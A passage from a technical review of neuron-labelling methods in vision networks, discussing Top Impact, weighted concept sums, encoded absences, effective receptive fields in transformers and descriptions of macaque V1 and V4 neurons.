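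*Top Impact* is the share of a unit's total impact that falls on the fraction β of images with the highest activation:

TI(β) = (sum of |impact| over the top fraction β) / (sum of |impact| over all images)

If activation were unrelated to impact, TI(β) would equal β. If the unit affected only its top 50 images out of 50,000, TI(0.001) would be 100%. The table gives Oikarinen and Weng's averages from the network's first layer to its last group of layers, layer 4.

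| Images included | First layer | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | All units |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.08% | 0.11% | 0.27% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 0.45% | 0.57% | 1.37% | 2.01% | 1.52% |
| Top 1,000 (2%) | 2.7% | 3.5% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 5,000 (10%) | 12.4% | 14.8% | 16.5% | 28.3% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 25,000 (50%) | 55.2% | 59.5% | 62.1% | 76.9% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

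MILAN's 15 images account for about 0.26% of a unit's total effect, and CLIP-Dissect's 100 images account for 1.5%. Even a label that described the top 5,000 images perfectly would leave out more than two thirds of the effect.

Although the top images carry a small share of the total effect, each one matters more than the average image. The top 0.2% of images carry 1.52% of the effect, so each matters about 7.6 times as much as the average image (1.52/0.2). This ratio is about 10 in layer 4 and only 1.6 in the first layer. Further down the layer 4 ranking, each of the next 900 images matters about 6.4 times as much as the average, each of the 4,000 after those 3.2 times, and each image in the bottom half only 0.3 times. Each of the top 100 images in layer 4 therefore matters about 32 times as much as an image in the bottom half.

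Oikarinen and Weng's description of the impact as "distributed quite evenly across all inputs" fits the first layer but not layer 4, where most object labels belong. In layer 4, the top images account for little of a unit's total effect, mainly because there are so few of them. For 100 images to account for half of a unit's effect, each would need to have 250 times the effect of the average image.

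Some of the concentration in layer 4 follows from the network's architecture. After this layer, ResNet-50 only averages each channel over the image and multiplies it by a weight for each class. Zeroing a channel therefore shifts every class score in proportion to the channel's activation, so the top images get the largest shift whatever they show. For one unit in this layer, activations ran from 6.4 to 7.8 on the top 0.01% of images and from 1.1 to 2.9 on those between the top 1% and the top 10%. Impact per image falls off at a broadly similar rate, so these averages give no evidence that a unit does something special at the very top of its range.

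### Small changes that cancel

Top Impact adds up absolute values, so an image on which the unit does harm counts as much as one on which it helps. This makes sense because a unit that corrects one answer and spoils another has changed two answers, even though overall accuracy stays the same. But adding absolute values also lets many tiny changes build up.

A hypothetical unit helps by 10 points on each of its top 100 images. On the other 49,900, it shifts the result by 1.3 points, helping on half and hurting on the other half. The top images account for 1,000 points of change and the others for 64,870, so Top Impact is 1,000/65,870, or 1.5%, the same as the measured average. But the small changes cancel out, so the unit's whole net benefit comes from its top 100 images. A second unit could have the same Top Impact and help steadily across its activation range. Readers can't distinguish these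 two units using the published averages.

Zero ablation probably adds to the small changes, because zeroing a unit that is moderately active on almost every image disturbs the later layers on all of them. Computing Top Impact again with mean ablation, and reporting signed changes next to absolute ones, would be easy and would resolve much of the doubt.

### Unit 136

Images in the middle of a neuron's activation range can also show something that the top images don't. Oikarinen and Weng divided the activations of layer 4's unit 136 into eight equal intervals, from zero to the maximum, and recorded which ImageNet categories appeared in each. The images showed snow and skiing at high activations, and dogs and similar animals at lower ones. Tools that work from top images described only the snow.

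Most of such a unit's total effect could come from dog photographs. ImageNet's validation set has 5,900 of them but only about 200 photographs of snowmobiles, skis and sleds. If each snow photograph had an impact of 10 and each dog photograph an impact of 1, the snow photographs would account for 2,000 points and the dog photographs for 5,900. The label "snow" would then name what the unit responds to most strongly but omit the dogs, which account for most of its effect. Someone who wanted to delete the unit would need to know that it also affects dog photographs.

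I would still be careful with unit 136 itself.

Dogs make up almost 12% of the validation set, so about one image in eight would show a dog even in an interval where the unit had no preference. The lower intervals are evidence of a second role only to the extent that dogs are clearly more common there than one in eight. The two roles may also be connected, since ImageNet includes photographs of dog sleds. Editing a dog out of an indoor photograph would test whether dogs raise the activation without snow, and ablating the unit on dog photographs would test whether the network uses that response.

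### Fitting a weighted sum of concepts

A single word can't describe a unit like this, and a logical formula such as "snow OR dog" treats both as equally good reasons to fire. Oikarinen and Weng instead describe a unit by a weighted sum that predicts its activation:

predicted activation = w₁·P(c₁) + w₂·P(c₂) + … + constant

Here P(c) is the probability that concept c is present in the image, and the weight w says how much the concept adds. The sum for unit 136 begins with 2.78 for "snowmobile", 2.60 for "ski" and 1.97 for "sled". The fitting works as follows:

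1. Estimate P(c) for every concept and every probe image. One version uses the dataset's own labels and the broader categories above them. The other uses SigLIP with a list of 8,438 concepts.
2. On 70% of the images, fit weights for all the concepts at once. The procedure minimises the squared prediction error plus a penalty that consists almost entirely of the sum of the absolute weights. The penalty pushes most weights to zero.
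3. Build a short list, one concept at a time. At each step, try the ten remaining concepts with the highest weights and add the one that most improves the correlation with the unit's activation on another 10% of the images. Stop when no concept improves it by more than 0.02, or when the list has ten concepts.
4. Fit the weights of the chosen concepts again, this time without the penalty.

The last 20% of the images are for testing. SigLIP suits the first step better than CLIP because CLIP's usual calculation makes the candidate words' probabilities sum to 1, so raising one word's probability lowers the others'. SigLIP rates each word separately, so an image can score highly for both "dog" and "sled". Running the images through SigLIP once takes about half an hour, and each unit then takes about four seconds.

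For another unit in layer 4, which CLIP-Dissect had labelled "lobster", the sum was 2.45·P(decapod crustacean) + 1.30·P(wind instrument) + 0.47. It predicts an activation of 2.92 when an image is certain to show a lobster, 1.77 when it is certain to show a trumpet and 0.47 when it shows neither. The sum adds trumpets to the "lobster" label, but it doesn't establish that either object causes the firing. Network Dissection labelled the same unit "hand" and MILAN called it "human hands", so the unit may be responding to the hands of people holding lobsters and trumpets. The SigLIP version's candidate labels also included Network Dissection's word list, yet the result was still seafood, crustaceans and wind instruments, which is weak evidence against the hands explanation.

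### Predicting the activation from the label

To compare these sums with ordinary labels, Oikarinen and Weng used *simulation*, a test that other researchers had developed for language models. A simulator receives only the label and a new image and predicts the unit's activation. Their simulator is a different SigLIP model from the one that helps produce the labels, so the two are less likely to make the same error about a word's meaning. The simulator treats a one-word label as a sum with one term.

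*Correlation scoring* measures how closely the predictions follow the real activations over all 10,000 test images. *Ablation scoring* puts the predictions into the network in place of the real activations and measures how far this changes the loss:

ablation score = 1 − (total change in loss with predicted activations) / (total change in loss with the unit's average activation)

Both totals add up absolute changes, and the researchers first rescale the predictions to match the size of the real activations. A perfect prediction scores 1, and a label that does no better than the unit's average scores 0. The table gives the average scores for layer 4 of ResNet-50.

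| Label from | Correlation | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.09 | 0.014 |
| Network Dissection | 0.12 | 0.017 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.19 | 0.022 |
| Linear Explanations with dataset labels | 0.29 | 0.043 |
| Linear Explanations with SigLIP | 0.38 | 0.073 |

The weighted sums do about twice as well as CLIP-Dissect on correlation and more than three times as well on ablation. They have some advantages here, because their concepts are chosen by how well they predict activations over the whole range, which is what the test measures, while CLIP-Dissect picks a word that fits the strongest activations. The sums also contain between four and five concepts on average.

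Length can't be the whole explanation, though. In the transformer ViT-B/16, the SigLIP sums averaged only 1.8 concepts and still reached a correlation of 0.35, against 0.17 for CLIP-Dissect. The SigLIP sums did benefit somewhat from being scored with a related model, another SigLIP. With a CLIP model as the simulator, their correlation on ResNet-50 fell from 0.38 to 0.30 and CLIP-Dissect's fell from 0.19 to 0.17, but the order of the methods stayed the same.

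All the scores are low. A correlation of 0.38 means that the sum accounts for about 14% of the variation in the unit's activation, and 0.19 means less than 4%. The ablation scores are even lower, but they may add little information beyond the correlations. The best linear prediction with correlation ρ leaves an error √(1 − ρ²) times as large as the error from always guessing the average. If the change in loss is proportional to the size of the error, the ablation score should be about 1 − √(1 − ρ²). For a correlation of 0.377 this gives 0.074, and the measured score was 0.073. For 0.292 it gives 0.044, and the measured score was 0.043. The match is looser for the weaker methods, but Oikarinen and Weng also found a quadratic relationship between the two scores, as the formula predicts for small ρ. By this calculation, a label needs a correlation of 0.87 to reach an ablation score of 0.5.

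Ordinary labels predict most of a unit's activity badly, and labels meant to cover the whole range do only somewhat better. The sums should be most useful in the early layers, where impact is spread most evenly, but they do worst there, with the SigLIP sums reaching correlations of only 0.22 to 0.27. Oikarinen and Weng think this is partly because their simulator scores whole images and can't indicate where in the image a unit should fire. They suspect that scores are low in general because many units have no short description, though some units do have one, since a few transformer units reached correlations above 0.9.

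### A separate label for each range

La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, group a unit's non-zero activations into five clusters of similar values and label each cluster, whereas a weighted sum gives one description for the whole range. To label a cluster, they run the search that Compositional Explanations runs on the strongest activations, with formulas of up to three concepts. They made five searches per unit practical by estimating the best score a formula could reach before computing it exactly, which cut the time for one search from over an hour to under two minutes.

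Their main experiments used a ResNet-18 trained on Places. Unit 368 matched windmills, closets and amusement parks in different parts of its activation range. Unit 455 matched streets throughout its range, in increasingly specific settings as the activation rose. Weak activations often surrounded the object that strong ones marked, so part of the lower range may be the edge of the same response rather than a response to something else.

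La Rosa and colleagues inspected 128 units by hand and judged that about 85% fired for unrelated concepts somewhere in their activation range. Mu and Andreas, who looked only at the strongest activations, had put the figure at 31%. La Rosa and colleagues warn that such judgements are subjective. A unit with five formulas also has more chances to include one that doesn't fit the others. Oikarinen and Weng object that five formulas of three concepts each are hard for people to understand, and they believe their own shorter sums of concepts are about as complete.

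To find out which ranges the network uses, La Rosa and colleagues masked the activations in one range at a time and counted how many of the network's predictions changed. They also counted how often a range received only an *unspecialised* label, usually a union of colours such as "black OR blue OR grey". The method gave the same kind of label to every range in untrained networks, so it defaults to these labels when there is nothing to find.

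| Part of the range | Predictions changed by masking | Units with an unspecialised label |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 9.7% | 93% |
| Second | 12.9% | 37% |
| Middle | 12.3% | 1% |
| Fourth | 11.6% | 0% |
| Highest | 13.8% | 0% |

They conclude that the whole range affects the network's decisions, which is true in that masking any of the ranges had consequences. But masking only the top 0.5% of positions, which Network Dissection labels, changed 12.9% of predictions, nearly as many as masking the entire highest range. The few strongest activations therefore seem to account for most of the highest range's effect. They also match or exceed the effect of each lower range, though each of those presumably covers many more positions.

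The experiment also lacks a control. Almost any disturbance will change some predictions, particularly on images that the network found difficult. Mean ablation within each range would be a better test, because any predictions that still changed would show that the network had been using the differences between images. La Rosa and colleagues also do not specify whether they masked one unit or a whole layer at once. Changes this large suggest that they masked many units, so we can learn little from them about how much any one unit's weak activations matter.

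### Are weak activations worth labelling?

SIEVE and other tools that start from top images exclude weak activations. One defence is that weak activations are ambiguous, since background influences largely determine them. People's trouble with less extreme images and the poor fit of CLIP-Dissect's labels beyond the top 0.1% also suggest that weak activations are ambiguous.

The unspecialised labels support this defence only for the lowest range, since nearly every unit in the same network had a specific label for the middle range. Unspecialised labels also seem to come from activations near zero rather than from the lowest activations. In a DenseNet-161 layer whose activations can be negative, 95% of units had unspecialised labels for the middle range, compared with only 5% for each of the lowest and highest ranges. A strongly negative activation in such a layer can evidently be as specific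 as a strongly positive one, and a tool that uses only the top images will miss it.

An unspecialised label means only that no formula of three concepts from a fixed list fitted well, so the network may still use the activation. A specific label doesn't prove that the middle range means what the label says, because the method only measures overlap. The objection is therefore a good reason not to label values near zero, but it can't justify stopping at 100 images.

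### Neurons in CLIP that matter on few images

A result from CLIP gives stronger support for concentrating on a few images. *Interpreting the Second-Order Effects of Neurons in CLIP* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2024) studies ViT-B/32, a 12-layer version of CLIP's image network, and reports that each neuron's effect is significant on less than 2% of images.

They did not measure effects by ordinary ablation, because later layers tend to compensate for a missing neuron. The direct route from a neuron to the output carries almost nothing in CLIP, so they followed a route with one stop. A neuron adds its activation, in a fixed direction, to the network's running description of each patch. Attention heads in later layers then carry parts of those descriptions to the output. The *second-order effect* is everything that the neuron contributes in this way:

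second-order effect = sum, over patches and later heads, of (activation on the patch × attention the head pays to the patch) × (a fixed direction for that neuron and head)

The effect is a vector in the space where CLIP compares images with texts, and its norm measures its size. The formula leaves out how the neuron affects later neurons and the attention pattern.

Gandelsman and colleagues then replaced the second-order effects of all the neurons in a layer with their averages and measured CLIP's accuracy on ImageNet. For layer 9, accuracy fell to 29.6%. When they instead replaced the same neurons' activations and let the later layers respond, accuracy was 52.3%, so compensation by later layers can hide much of what neurons do.

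The evidence for the 2% comes from two partial versions of this test. In one, the researchers replaced each neuron's effect only on the 100 images where that effect was largest, and accuracy fell significantly. In the other, they replaced the smaller effects and kept the large ones, and accuracy hardly changed. They did not set a threshold for a significant effect and count how many images passed it for each neuron. The 100 images would be 0.2% of the full validation set, or 2% of a sample of 5,000, the size they used to compute the averages.

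The finding therefore concerns a whole layer. CLIP still classifies ImageNet photographs about as well when each neuron in the layer keeps its actual value on only a small share of images and is set to its average on the rest. This result is impressive because the test removes the small effects of thousands of neurons at once, and no neuron in the layer can make up for another.

Even the images on which a neuron had its largest effects did not always share one theme. Neuron 2914 had large effects on both cars and boats, and its descriptions included "yacht" and "cabriolet". Gandelsman and colleagues used such overlaps to generate images that mislead CLIP, combining an object with things that the same neurons associate with a different class. For a classifier choosing between dogs and deer, an average of 22.7 out of 100 generated images succeeded, compared with 0.3 when the neurons were chosen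 at random. For four other pairs of classes, between 5 and 8 succeeded. The descriptions can therefore predict some of the network's mistakes, but most of the generated images failed to mislead it. A single label based on the top few images would miss some of these overlaps even if every neuron mattered on only 2% of images.

### Whether the results conflict

The experiments differ in almost every respect, which may explain why the top 2% of images account for only about 10% of a unit's effect in one, while a neuron matters on less than 2% of images in another.

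| | Top Impact | Masking of ranges | Second-order test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | ResNet-50 | ResNet-18 | CLIP ViT-B/32 |
| Selects by | activation on the image | activation at each position | size of the effect |
| Removes | one unit's whole activation | activations in one range | one route to the output, for all neurons in a layer |
| Measures | absolute changes in accuracy and loss | changed predictions | overall accuracy |

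The outcome measure probably matters most. Small effects in random directions barely change overall accuracy. If 3,000 neurons each shift a score by 1.3 points, up or down at random, the shifts typically add up to about 70 points, not 3,900. Each shift would count in full toward Top Impact. The imaginary unit that helps on 100 images and makes small, cancelling changes elsewhere could therefore pass the CLIP test and still have a Top Impact of 1.5%. The masking result fits too, since a tenth of predictions can change while accuracy stays about the same, if some wrong answers become right and others change to a different wrong answer.

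How the images are ranked matters almost as much. Gandelsman and colleagues selected images by the size of a neuron's effect, while labelling tools select them by activation. The two rankings can differ because an attention head may attend only weakly to the patch where a neuron is most active. If the large effects fell mostly on moderately active images, each CLIP neuron would still matter on only a few images, but labels based on the top-activating images would describe the wrong ones. The 2% result supports describing a small set of images per neuron, but it doesn't show that the top-activating images are that set.

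These measurements are compatible, but people draw conflicting conclusions from them. Oikarinen and Weng think a label should explain the effect outside the top images. But much of that effect could be small disturbances that a network doesn't need, based on the CLIP evidence.

One experiment on a single network could decide between these readings. For every unit in a layer, the experiment would keep the activation on the 2% of images where it is highest and replace it on the remaining images with its average over them. It would then measure overall accuracy, the number of changed predictions, and the signed change in loss on each image. The same procedure would be repeated with the 2% of images on which the unit has the largest effect, and with a random 2% as a control. The whole-layer version needs only a few passes through the validation set. Running it on both ResNet-50 and CLIP would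 show whether the type of network explains any of the difference, and running it on one unit at a time would show how much other units compensate.

If the network kept its accuracy and nearly all its individual answers with only the highest activations intact, labels from top images would describe the right part of the range, and most of the remaining 90% of Top Impact would be of little interest. If it kept them only with the largest effects intact, tools should collect and label the images on which a unit has the most effect. If both versions changed many answers and the loss rose steadily across the middle of the range, units would need something like the weighted sums, but with much better predictions than the current ones give. The result may well vary by layer. In ResNet-50's first layer, the top 2% of images carry only 2.7% of the effect, so keeping only the highest activations is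 very unlikely to preserve the network's accuracy and answers. In layer 4 they carry 13.6%, and the result is harder to predict.

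## When something other than the labelled thing drives the neuron

The bird unit may be responding to the feeder rather than the bird, and the feeder is in plain view next to the bird. Other causes are harder to find by looking at top images. A unit may fire because something is missing from the image, or because of something far from where the unit is most active.

### Causes that the top images leave out

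In another invented example, bird feeders activate a unit and squirrels suppress it. The unit's top images show feeders without squirrels, and since most of those feeders have birds on them, a tool labels the unit "bird". An experimenter who edits the birds and feeders can correct the label to "feeder", but she won't learn that squirrels suppress the unit, because none of her images contains one.

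Hesse and colleagues call this an *encoded absence*. If C again marks whether a concept is present and x is the rest of the image, a unit encodes the concept's absence in the context x when

f(x, C = 1) < f(x, C = 0).

This reverses the inequality that must hold if "bird" names a cause of the firing. Under the definition, a "concept" can be any family of image patterns that lower the activation, even if people have no word for it.

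Two weights are enough to build such a unit. Let one unit in the previous layer detect feeders and another detect squirrels, each with an activation of 0 or 1:

activation = max(0, 2·feeder − 3·squirrel)

A feeder alone gives 2, and adding a squirrel gives 2 − 3 = −1, which the network turns into 0. Without the positive weight, the unit would never fire. Hesse and colleagues point out that the positive input can also come from an average over the previous layer or from a constant. With a constant, the unit would fire on every image without a squirrel, and its top images would have nothing visible in common.

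Looking at the whole activation range doesn't necessarily help. The network sets negative values to 0, so something that suppresses the unit can look the same as something the unit ignores. For example, a feeder with a squirrel and an empty lawn both give 0. Hesse and colleagues make this objection to Oikarinen and Weng's weighted sums, which describe ResNet-50's units by their activations after that step.

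They propose two remedies. One is to look for the images, or parts of images, with the lowest values before the network removes negative ones. The other changes how researchers use *attribution*, a family of methods that estimate how much each part of an image raises or lowers a chosen activation or output. Researchers usually compute attributions for the "Irish setter" score on photographs of Irish setters, but these can't show whether the network also uses the absence of a spaniel's snout as evidence for a setter. *Non-target attribution* computes attributions for the same score on photographs of other things, so a spaniel's snout can appear with a negative value.

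### The green-pixel network

Hesse and colleagues trained a network small enough that we can tell from its weights what it had learned. Each image was a black square of 32 × 32 pixels with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels scattered over it. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the network had to tell which images did. It had two hidden units, no constant terms, and two outputs, which we can call "green" and "no green".

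After training, one hidden unit responded to green and the other to red and blue. The "no green" output had a positive weight from the red-and-blue unit and a negative weight from the green unit, as in the two-weight construction. It averaged 0.22 on images without a green pixel and −0.11 when the researchers added one. Each image had about ten other pixels, which together produced the 0.22, or about 0.022 each. The green pixel lowered the output by 0.33, about as much as 15 other pixels would raise it.

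The parts of images that most activate the "no green" neuron show red and blue pixels, while the parts that activate it least show the green pixel. A label based on the red and blue pixels would correctly identify the source of the neuron's positive input, but it would not help explain the decision, because those pixels are equally common in both halves of the dataset.

Red pixels suppress the "green" output because its weights mirror those of the other output, even though red pixels carry no information about the answer. A unit can therefore meet the definition even if the suppression doesn't help the network. Training also didn't always succeed, and the reported result is the best of five attempts. That is acceptable for showing that a network can learn an encoded absence, but it doesn't show how often larger networks do.

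### Pasting patches into photographs

To look for encoded absences in ImageNet networks, Hesse and colleagues took each channel or neuron in the last layer before the classifier and found the 100 validation images that activated it most. They then pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a random corner of each image and measured the activation again. The patches came from other ImageNet photographs and were either random, among those that activated the unit most, or among the eight that activated it least. The table gives the average activation over all units.

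| Network | No patch | Random patch | Least-activating patch | Most-activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

In VGG19, an older convolutional network, a random patch lowered the activation by 10% and a least-activating patch lowered it by 68%, although each patch covers less than 5% of a standard-sized image. The random patches serve as a control because they cover the same area and have equally unnatural edges. Larger least-activating patches lowered the activation more, with VGG19's average falling to 2.14 for 32-pixel patches and −0.38 for 64-pixel patches.

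The result for the transformer ViT-B/16 is weaker. A transformer classifier usually reads its answer from an extra position, the *class token*, which hardly reacted to the pasted patches. The researchers therefore recorded the lowest activation at any position. Random patches lowered that value by 0.04 and least-activating ones by 0.10. But the lowest value may come from the pasted patch itself, which the researchers chose because the neuron responds little to it. The patch could therefore lower the recorded value without changing the neuron's response to the rest of the photograph.

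The convolutional results may have a milder version of this problem. They are averages over all positions, and some are negative, so the researchers evidently measured them before the network sets negative values to zero. A patch that produced a large negative value in its own corner would lower the average, but later layers would receive much less of that change once the value became zero. The drop from 2.98 to 0.94 fits the definition of an encoded absence, but it probably overstates how much suppression reaches the rest of the network.

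Compared with random patches, least-activating patches had a statistically significant effect on all 512 channels in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. Hesse and colleagues conclude that most units encode absences. This is less surprising than it sounds, since almost any unit will respond less to its least-activating patches from 50,000 photographs than to random ones.

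When a ResNet-50 channel was important for recognising one class, its least-activating patches often came from similar classes. For example, the least-activating patches for a channel important for Border Collies included Leonbergers, another dog breed. This would help the network distinguish similar breeds, but a label based on the top images would not mention it. The evidence is only a set of examples, and the researchers picked three of the eight patches for each channel by hand, which they acknowledge makes the channels look more consistent than they are.

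To test whether suppression affects the network's answers, Hesse and colleagues took every photograph that ResNet-50 classified correctly, identified the channel that mattered most for the answer, and pasted that channel's eight least-activating patches along the photograph's border. The answer changed for 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch can also add evidence for another answer, as a pasted Leonberger head does for "Leonberger". When the researchers allowed only changes that raised no unit's activation, the answer changed for 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Suppression alone therefore changed a few percent of answers, and most of the 84% presumably came from what the patches added. The researchers consider the estimate conservative because they used only one channel's patches.

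### Why a logical NOT is different

Labels from Compositional Explanations can contain NOT, but these NOTs don't seem to capture the absences that neurons encode. Hesse and colleagues tested this by pasting patches of the excluded concept into images. For VGG19 channels with a NOT in their formula, the average activation was 2.53 with random patches and 2.51 with patches of the excluded concept. For ResNet-50, it was 0.15 with both.

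The search scores a formula only by overlap, so adding "AND NOT water" improves the score if the unit is rarely active on pixels that annotators marked as water. This would be true both of a unit that water suppresses and of one that water does not affect. The NOT in such a label is therefore a claim about association, like the rest of the formula.

### Skin lesions and coloured patches

Overlooking an absence can matter in practice. In a well-known collection of skin-lesion photographs, some images of benign lesions also show a brightly coloured patch, and networks can learn to treat the patch as a sign that the lesion is benign. Hesse and colleagues exaggerated this flaw by adding an artificial patch to every benign training image and to no malignant one. They then trained a variant of ResNet-50 in three ways:

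- without any correction;
- with a penalty whenever the patch contributed to the "benign" score;
- with a penalty whenever the patch contributed to either score, positively or negatively.

The second version is a standard way to remove a known bias. The table gives the share of test images that each network classified correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Training | Benign, no patch | Malignant, no patch | Malignant, with patch |
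|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 4% | 99% | 0% |
| Penalty on the "benign" score | 66% | 88% | 17% |
| Penalty on both scores | 74% | 88% | 43% |

The standard correction seems to work fairly well on images without a patch, but the last column shows that adding a coloured patch made the corrected network miss most malignant lesions. A high "benign" score no longer required a patch, but a high "malignant" score still depended on the patch being absent. Attribution maps for the "malignant" score support this explanation, because they mark the patch as negative evidence.

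Penalising both scores more than doubled accuracy on malignant lesions with a patch. Accuracy on images without patches averaged 81%, the same as for a network trained on unbiased data. But adding a patch still reduced accuracy on malignant lesions from 88% to 43% (last column), which means that much of the network's reliance on the patch's absence remained, although Hesse and colleagues conclude that the method successfully removed the bias. In a repeat with a transformer and the bias reversed at test time, accuracy was 16% without correction, 56% with the standard penalty and only 60% with both scores penalised.

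These results concern a network's outputs, not labels for hidden units. But an auditor who found no hidden unit labelled "coloured patch" could make the same mistake, because the bias might depend on a unit that the patch suppresses.

### Active in one place because of another

Labelling tools often use a heatmap of where a neuron is active to decide which part of an image to describe. In a transformer, this can lead them to describe the wrong part, because after a few attention layers the activations at one position can depend on the whole image. For example, a neuron may be most active on a patch of floor because of something on the other side of the room.

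In an extreme case, *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (2023) found that positions with unusually large values in a big transformer tend to lie in plain background. A classifier given the values from just one of these positions identified the image's category much more accurately than one given the values from an ordinary position. The paper hypothesises that large, well-trained transformers learn to recognise patches with little useful content and reuse their positions to store information about the whole image. *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (2025) traced the large values to a small set of neurons. A tool that labelled one of these neurons from its most active patches might well label it "sky" or "blank wall".

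*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) found a related pattern in DINO, a family of general-purpose vision transformers. For classes such as rabbit, fox and cat, the most important features usually included one that was active everywhere except on the animal. Removing the animal made the activation vanish, so the animal must have been causing it, even though the heatmap makes the feature look like a background detector. The paper calls these features "Elsewhere" concepts and interprets them as meaning that the object is in the picture but not at this position. An accurate label would need to include both conditions.

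*Causal Feature Explanation* (CaFE), the method that Han, Kim and Kwak (2025), in *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, introduced, looks for the cause directly. They trained SAEs on each layer of a large CLIP transformer. For a feature k and an image I, they take the position where the feature is most active and use attribution to estimate how much each patch p of the original image contributed to that activation, zₖ. The result is the feature's *effective receptive field* on that image:

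ERFₖ(I) = {(p, A(p | zₖ, I)) : p in I}

Here A is the estimated contribution. They prefer to compute it with AttnLRP, which starts from the feature's activation and works backwards through the network, dividing the amount at each step among the inputs that produced it. AttnLRP includes the attention steps, so it can follow information that has moved between positions.

For one feature, the most active position was on a floor in the background, but the effective receptive field covered some spilled pills. Han and colleagues report that the feature fires only when the pills appear together with a frowning face, and they call it "Despair". Another feature seemed to respond to open mouths but turned out to need eyes and a nose as well, so they call it "roaring face". Attribution identifies the parts of the image that matter, but researchers still have to choose the label. "Despair" is a guess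 at what pills and a frown have in common, and "overdose" would fit the same evidence.

Such features are a minority, so for most features in this model the heatmap points to roughly the right place. Han and colleagues inspected the first 100 features in each layer by hand and counted those whose active patches didn't match the effective receptive field. They found few below layer 9, and those were active only at the class token. The share peaked at about 14% in layer 22, near the end of the network. They admit that these judgements are subjective.

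They tested the method by *insertion*. Starting from a blank image, they added patches of the original photograph one at a time and measured how quickly the feature's activation recovered. It recovered faster when they added patches in CaFE's order than when they started with the patches where the feature was most active. CaFE's order was modestly better even for features whose heatmaps looked right. They present these results only as curves, without summary numbers, so the size of the advantage is hard to state. They also claim in the abstract that CaFE is better at suppressing activations. Testing that would require deletion, but they describe only insertion. Deletion would also be more informative for "Despair", because covering the pills or the face separately would show whether the feature needs both.

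### Different properties in the same place

Even a perfect effective receptive field can't separate two properties of the same patch. If a feature's top images all show birds with pale, spread tails, the feature might respond to the colour, to the pose, or to flight. To tell these apart, Gu, Beattie and colleagues (2026), in *From Activation to Intervention*, strengthen or weaken an SAE feature and display the result with a decoder, a second network that turns the first network's internal numbers back into a picture. Strengthening the tail feature made the tail whiter but did not change the pose.

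To check whether such pictures help, they gave a language model different kinds of evidence about a feature and asked which of two similar photographs activated it more. They used 1,000 features with five pairs each, and guessing would be right half the time. For a dataset of bird photographs and features from DINOv3, the results were:

| Evidence about the feature | Correct |
|---|---|
| Written description | 62.8% |
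| Top images | 66.3% |
| Top images and decoded pictures | 68.2% |
| Top images and low-activation images | 73.0% |
| All three kinds of image | 74.8% |

The decoded pictures helped a little here, as they did on most other datasets, but on ImageNet with DINOv3 they slightly lowered accuracy. They are also imperfect evidence, because when the researchers edited features of single patches, the feature's measured activation moved in the intended direction only 64.4% of the time.

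Adding low-activation images helped more, with gains of 1.7 to 6.9 points across all eight combinations of dataset and network. Some of this gain could come from elimination, as in Colin and colleagues' control experiment, although Gu and colleagues made elimination harder by using pairs of similar photographs. An SAE feature may also be at zero on a low-activation image simply because the thing it responds to is missing, rather than because something in the image suppresses it.

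### Describing monkey neurons from both ends

Neuroscientists have gone further in using both ends of the activation range. *Letting the Neural Code Speak* (Lad, Franke and colleagues, 2026) gives written descriptions of what excites and what suppresses neurons in two areas of the macaque brain, V1 and V4. V1, the first visual area of the cortex, responds to simple patterns such as edges, while V4 responds to combinations of shape, colour and texture. The researchers could not show a monkey a million photographs, so they used *digital twins*, which are networks trained on recorded responses to predict how real neurons would respond to new images.

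1. Run 1.2 million ImageNet photographs through the twin and take the 15 with the highest and the 15 with the lowest predicted response for each neuron.
2. Have a vision-language model write a detailed caption for each photograph, then have it summarise what the captions in each group share.
3. Write 15 image prompts from each summary and generate the images.
4. Rotate, shift and rescale each image slightly (the rotations cover the full circle), and keep the version with the most extreme predicted response.
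5. See where the best image falls among the responses to ordinary photographs.

The fourth step is needed because a phrase such as "fine diagonal stripes" doesn't specify the exact angle a V1 neuron prefers. But this step could also produce extreme responses by trial and error, so the researchers ran the same search on random photographs. The table shows how many neurons reached the most extreme 5% and 1% of their range, with the figures for random photographs in brackets.

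| Area and description | Neurons | Extreme 5% | Extreme 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| V4, what excites | 205 | 96.1% (8.8%) | 84.4% (0.0%) |
| V4, what suppresses | 166 | 97.6% (13.3%) | 78.9% (0.0%) |
| V1, what excites | 438 | 96.1% (8.1%) | 80.6% (0.7%) |
| V1, what suppresses | 343 | 56.6% (23.5%) | 47.8% (4.0%) |

In V4, descriptions of what suppresses a neuron worked about as well as descriptions of what excites it, but in V1 they worked much less well. Lad and colleagues suggest that a V1 neuron may be suppressed by too many different patterns for one description to cover, or that language and image generators are too imprecise for such simple features.

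The test is lenient, because a description passes if a single generated image succeeds. The researchers also ran it on the twins, not on the animals. The V4 twin bases its predictions on the channels of a ResNet-50, so the V4 result is partly about describing combinations of that artificial network's channels. The researchers had already excluded about half of the V4 neurons because the twin predicted them poorly. They also acknowledge that ImageNet or similar images shaped every model in the process, which may make the descriptions look more successful than they would be on other kinds of image. This bias is unlikely to explain the whole result, given the comparison with random photographs.

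A low response could also mean that an image lacks what the neuron prefers. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, provide better evidence of suppression because they compared recorded responses with each neuron's firing rate while the monkey looked at a plain grey screen. They picked the photograph for which the twin predicted the lowest response, choosing only from test photographs the monkeys had seen. For neurons that normally fire at a moderate rate, the recorded response to this photograph tended to be below the grey-screen rate. For neurons that are nearly silent most of the time, the twin's choice was no better than random, as expected, because they have almost no firing to suppress. Lad and colleagues therefore wrote suppressing descriptions only for the neurons that normally fire at a moderate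 rate.

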